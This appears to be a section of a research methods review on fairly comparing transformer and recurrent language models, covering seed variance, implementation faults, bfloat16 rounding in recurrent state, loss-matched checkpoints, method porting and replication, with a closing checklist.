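A difference between two matched models can come from chance, a faulty or badly tuned model, rounding errors, a gap in general ability, or a badly adapted method. Researchers should check these explanations before they attribute the difference to the architecture.

### Chance differences between seeds

To judge a difference between architectures, we need to know how much models of the same architecture vary between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this for transformers by training Pythia nine more times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original, the ten models at each size share a corpus and a recipe but differ in their initial weights and the order of their documents.

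Average scores varied little between seeds, but individual answers varied more. At the end of training, models of the same size agreed on multiple-choice answers with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally common answers, two such models would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. A Pythia and a Mamba that disagree on a third of the questions may therefore differ no more than two Pythias do.

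Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with accuracy on at least one task more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410M models (seeds 3 and 4) with spikes in their training loss. Seed 4's average accuracy was about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and accounted for roughly four fifths of the variance among the ten 410M models. If two in ten runs are outliers like these, a comparison with one model per architecture has a 36% chance of including at least one.

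Training logs can reveal such spikes, but they are a poor substitute for repeated runs. Both outlier runs showed unusual parameter behavior long before their scores dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final performance only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. They also mention an earlier project that trained ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models from different seeds, but its checkpoints are not public.

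Safety behaviour can vary a good deal between seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 harmful prompts.

| What differs between two models | Correlation of their refusal patterns |
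|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and dataset | 0.779 |

Rerunning pretraining with the same seed on different hardware produced models that were barely more alike than models trained with different seeds, so fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model.

The overall refusal rate depended more on the data. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as in the protocol for the Olmo pair, therefore underestimates the variation due to chance. By these figures, the standard deviation among models trained on the same data is about 1.6 times what the post-training seeds alone would show. Adding more fine-tuning seeds can't correct this underestimate, because Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid each come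 from a single pretraining run.

*A hypothetical example.* Suppose a steering method succeeds on 70% of prompts in a transformer and 62% in a recurrent model, and that the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points for both. With n models per architecture, the standard error of the difference is

SE = 3 × √(2/n)

| Models per architecture | Standard error | 95% interval for the 8-point difference |
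|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | −0.3 to 16.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 4.1 to 11.9 |

With one model per architecture, the interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. The researcher would also have to take the standard deviation from another study, because it can't be estimated from a single model. With six per architecture, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand comparisons.

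The standard deviation is also an estimate, so if ten seeds give a value of 3, the true value could plausibly be between 2.1 and 5.5. At 5.5, the standard error for a single pair would be 7.8 points, almost as large as the difference.

If a suite has no repeated runs, comparing models with small design differences can give a rough idea of the noise. Merrill and colleagues trained four versions of their small hybrid, one for each combination of having or lacking an output gate and the doubled term in the delta rule. At 370 million parameters, three versions scored between 0.795 and 0.801 bits per byte, and the fourth scored a worse 0.828. The fourth did as well as the others at 760 million and 1 billion parameters, so its poor score at the smallest size was probably due to an unlucky run.

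The hybrid's lead of 0.013 over the transformer at 1 billion parameters is smaller than a chance error of about 0.03. Its lead at all seven sizes is better evidence that the difference is not due to chance. If only chance decided which architecture led at each size, one of the two would lead at all seven about once in 64 times.

### Faulty implementations and poor settings

Repeating a run does not reveal a mistake that affects every run. Ai2's March 2026 report listed 2.39 bits per byte for its pure Mamba-2 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.68 for the transformer. But NVIDIA had found Mamba-2 slightly ahead of a matched transformer at 8 billion parameters. The April version of Ai2's report gives very different Mamba-2 scores.

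| Model, bits per byte | 60M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, both versions | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2, March | 3.550 | 2.407 | 2.361 | 2.388 |
| Mamba-2, April | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, March | 1.306 | 0.911 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, April | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The gap at 1 billion parameters shrank from 1.71 to 0.04, and the revised discussion does not explain why. Since the transformer's scores stayed the same, the cause was probably in how Ai2 implemented, trained or evaluated the Mamba-2 models.

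The March figures already looked suspicious. The largest Mamba-2 model scored far worse than the smallest transformer, and increasing Mamba-2's size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters hardly helped. The Mamba-2 hybrid's scores went up and down as the models grew. The largest hybrid's score was 1.632 in the text but 0.770 in the table. In that version, Merrill and colleagues attributed the poor results to the "default implementation" of Mamba-2, but still used those results as a reason to choose Gated DeltaNet.

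Even the smaller gap in April is weak evidence that the Mamba-2 architecture is worse. The gap is 0.003 at 760 million parameters and 0.036 at the next size. Between the same two sizes, the Mamba-2 hybrid goes from 0.015 ahead of the transformer to 0.016 behind. Each score comes from one run, and all the models used the same optimiser settings. Training the largest Mamba-2 model at several learning rates would show whether the shared rate hurt its score.

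Ai2's and NVIDIA's Mamba-2 models also differ slightly in architecture. Ai2 added the transformer's MLP layers because its Mamba-2 models did worse without them, whereas NVIDIA's pure Mamba-2 has no separate MLPs. A researcher who wants to know which result holds for Mamba-2 should train both versions with the same code.

A trained model can also be corrupted when it is loaded. SemanticDiff's *[nemotron_h] respect _no_reinit flag on dt_bias and out_proj.weight* shows a fix to Hugging Face's Transformers library. From version 5.0, the library could rerun the routine that sets random starting weights after loading Nemotron-H's trained ones, overwriting the output matrix and one set of biases in the model's Mamba blocks. Such a fault could easily make a recurrent model look worse than a transformer, though it is not evidence of what caused Ai2's March scores.

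Before running new tests, researchers can check for such faults by comparing a few loaded matrices with the original file and reproducing a published loss or benchmark score.

### Rounding errors in the recurrent state

A recurrent model with the right weights can still lose accuracy while it generates text. The post-trained versions of Olmo Hybrid scored far lower until Merrill and colleagues changed two settings in vLLM, the software that generated the answers. They turned off compilation, which speeds up a model by reorganising its operations, and a shortcut for prompts that begin with the same text.

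Compilation can slightly change the result of a calculation. Merrill and colleagues suspect that these changes build up in the recurrent state, because each new state depends on the previous one. An attention layer stores each token's key and value separately, so it does not rewrite them as it processes later tokens.

Rounding can prevent a model's state from decaying as it should. Suppose one number in the state starts at 1.0 and should shrink by a factor of 0.999 at each token. After 1,000 tokens it should be about 0.37. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format, cannot represent 0.999 and rounds it to 1.0. If the software saves the state in bfloat16 after every token, the number stays at 1.0. In a 32-bit format, it would shrink almost exactly as intended.

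When Merrill and colleagues turned compilation back on but stored the state in 32 bits, the scores recovered to a similar level. This suggests that rounding contributes to the drop. The shared-prompt setting concerns attention, though, so recurrence may not explain all of it.

Storing the state in 32 bits needs little extra memory. It doubles the state of each Gated DeltaNet layer from about 1 to 2 MiB, still less than 1% of what a full attention layer stores at 32,768 tokens. Turning off compilation, however, reduced the hybrid's throughput in Ai2's speed tests by 25% for answers of 32,000 tokens and by about half for answers of 4,000.

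To check whether rounding errors affect a comparison, researchers can run each model twice on the same long text, one token at a time, once with the usual settings and once in 32 bits. If the recurrent model's probabilities differ more and more between the two runs as the text goes on, but the transformer's do not, the usual settings are distorting the comparison. The text should be fixed in advance, because if the models generate it themselves, a tiny difference in probabilities can change one word and then the text that follows.

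### Matching ability by comparing checkpoints

Loss-matched checkpoints help researchers avoid attributing a difference to the architecture or the method when the cause is that one model is better at the task, but not every suite includes them.

| Suite | Best available match |
|---|---|
| Parc | Any of 73 checkpoints per run, for all three architectures and six seeds |
| Transformer++ and Mamba-2, 2.7B | The final models, with perplexities of 6.13 and 6.09 |
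| Ai2's matched 1B models | Late checkpoints of the transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet model |
| Pythia and Mamba | Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-1.4B, with perplexities of 6.73 and 6.80 |
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | Olmo 3 at the end of pretraining and the hybrid at about 3.9 trillion tokens |
| NVIDIA's 8B models | None with a transformer, whose weights are not public |
| Allen-Zhu's models | None with a recurrent model, whose weights are not public |

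Pythia's 154 checkpoints don't help match the two families on perplexity at equal size, because Mamba's final perplexity is lower at every size they share and stopping Pythia earlier widens the gap. The closest match in perplexity listed pairs a Pythia with a Mamba half its size. If the method works equally well on both models in this pair, the difference seen at equal size may have come from Mamba's better predictions. If a difference remains, it could still come from the models' different sizes.

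The right checkpoint for the Olmo pair depends on what the researcher wants to equalise. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on Common Crawl after about 3.9 trillion tokens, but matched Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy after only about 3.1 trillion. A study of how models store knowledge might reasonably match the models on MMLU accuracy instead of loss. Ai2's public training logs show both measures over training, but researchers need to check that Ai2 has released weights close to the chosen point.

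Two earlier checkpoints with equal loss would be better matched than Olmo 3's final checkpoint and one from the middle of the hybrid's run, because their learning rates would be closer.

A single matched pair of checkpoints can still be misleading, so it is better to run the method on several checkpoints of each model and plot its success against loss. If the points for both architectures lie on the same curve, ability probably explains the difference. If one architecture's curve stays below the other's at equal loss, ability on the text used to measure loss does not explain the difference.

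Token counts are an unreliable substitute for measuring ability. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy declined in most of their smaller models between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, so a later checkpoint can be worse at a task than an earlier one.

### Separating a failed method from a failed port

When a method developed on transformers fails on a recurrent model, the researcher may have applied it in the wrong place. For example, someone who edited only Mamba's gate matrix could wrongly conclude that facts stored in Mamba are hard to edit.

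Recurrent models allow an unusually strict test of the code that changes their state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts of equal length, then copies the complete state of every layer, including the recent inputs to the short convolutions, from one run into the other. If both runs then receive the same next tokens, their predictions should be identical apart from rounding. Any larger difference means the code has missed part of the state or put it in the wrong place. For a hybrid, the researcher must also copy the stored keys and values.

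This test checks the code but not the choice of layer or component. To check that choice, researchers can train both models to show a simple behaviour whose cause they know, such as answering differently when a certain name appears. They can then see whether the method detects or changes the behaviour. If it fails in the recurrent model, they should try other layers and components before testing anything more complicated.

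It also helps to give the transformer the feature that might have caused the failure, such as the shared input and output matrix for the logit lens. If the method then fails in the same way on the transformer, recurrence is not needed to explain the result.

### Testing the cause and repeating the result

To attribute a difference to one part of an architecture, researchers need to change only that part. Merrill and colleagues tested the doubled term in Gated DeltaNet this way. Without it, their small recurrent model's accuracy at tracking state over a sequence of 64 updates fell from nearly perfect to 21%. Its accuracy at retrieving one of 64 stored bits fell only from 83% to 80%. The term therefore matters for state tracking in particular, at least on these tasks.

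The same change hardly affected the 1-billion-parameter hybrid's predictions of ordinary text, so this kind of state tracking is unlikely to explain much of the hybrid's advantage on such text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may conflict with their theory and that Gated DeltaNet could help for another reason.

Researchers should then repeat the result on a second family trained on different data. The weakness of recurrent models at copying and recall, for example, appears in Mamba models trained on the Pile, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, Ai2's Gated DeltaNet model and three recurrent designs in Allen-Zhu's suite. These projects used different data and training recipes, so one faulty implementation or unusual corpus cannot explain all the results.

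Most of the recurrent models' weakness on multiple-choice questions disappeared in NVIDIA's longer training run, so researchers should also check a result at more than one token budget where they can.

A practical plan is to start with Transformer++ and Mamba-2 at 2.7 billion parameters, then repeat the test on Ai2's 1-billion-parameter transformer and Gated DeltaNet model. The two pairs differ from each other in data, size and recurrent design, so the same result in both would be good evidence for a general difference. If the results disagree, the researcher will need further tests to find which of these differences matters. The researcher can avoid a selective comparison by choosing the test, and how large a difference would count, before looking at the second pair.

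### A checklist for comparisons

- *Model files.* Check the loaded weights and reproduce a published score.
- *Precision.* Repeat part of the test with the recurrent state in 32 bits.
- *Training.* Look for spikes in the loss and for larger models that do no better than smaller ones.
- *Seeds.* Report the variation between pretraining runs, or state which study the estimate comes from.
- *Settings.* Try the same number of learning rates for each architecture.
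- *Ability.* Compare the models at equal loss, on tasks that both can do.
- *Method.* Test the code and the choice of component on a behaviour with a known cause.
- *Cause.* Change one part of the architecture at a time.
- *Replication.* Repeat the test on another family, with the criteria set in advance.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One model of each architecture, with enough test items and no fault in the software | These two models differ. |
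| Several pretraining runs of each, with a difference larger than the variation between seeds | These two ways of training a model give different results. |
| The same difference with matched data, fair tuning, equal loss and a tested method | These two architectures differ at this size and on this data. |
| The difference disappears when one component changes | That component contributes to the difference under these conditions. |
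| The same result at several sizes and on other data | The difference between these two architectures is general. |
| The same result for several recurrent designs from independent teams | This class of architecture differs from transformers in this respect. |
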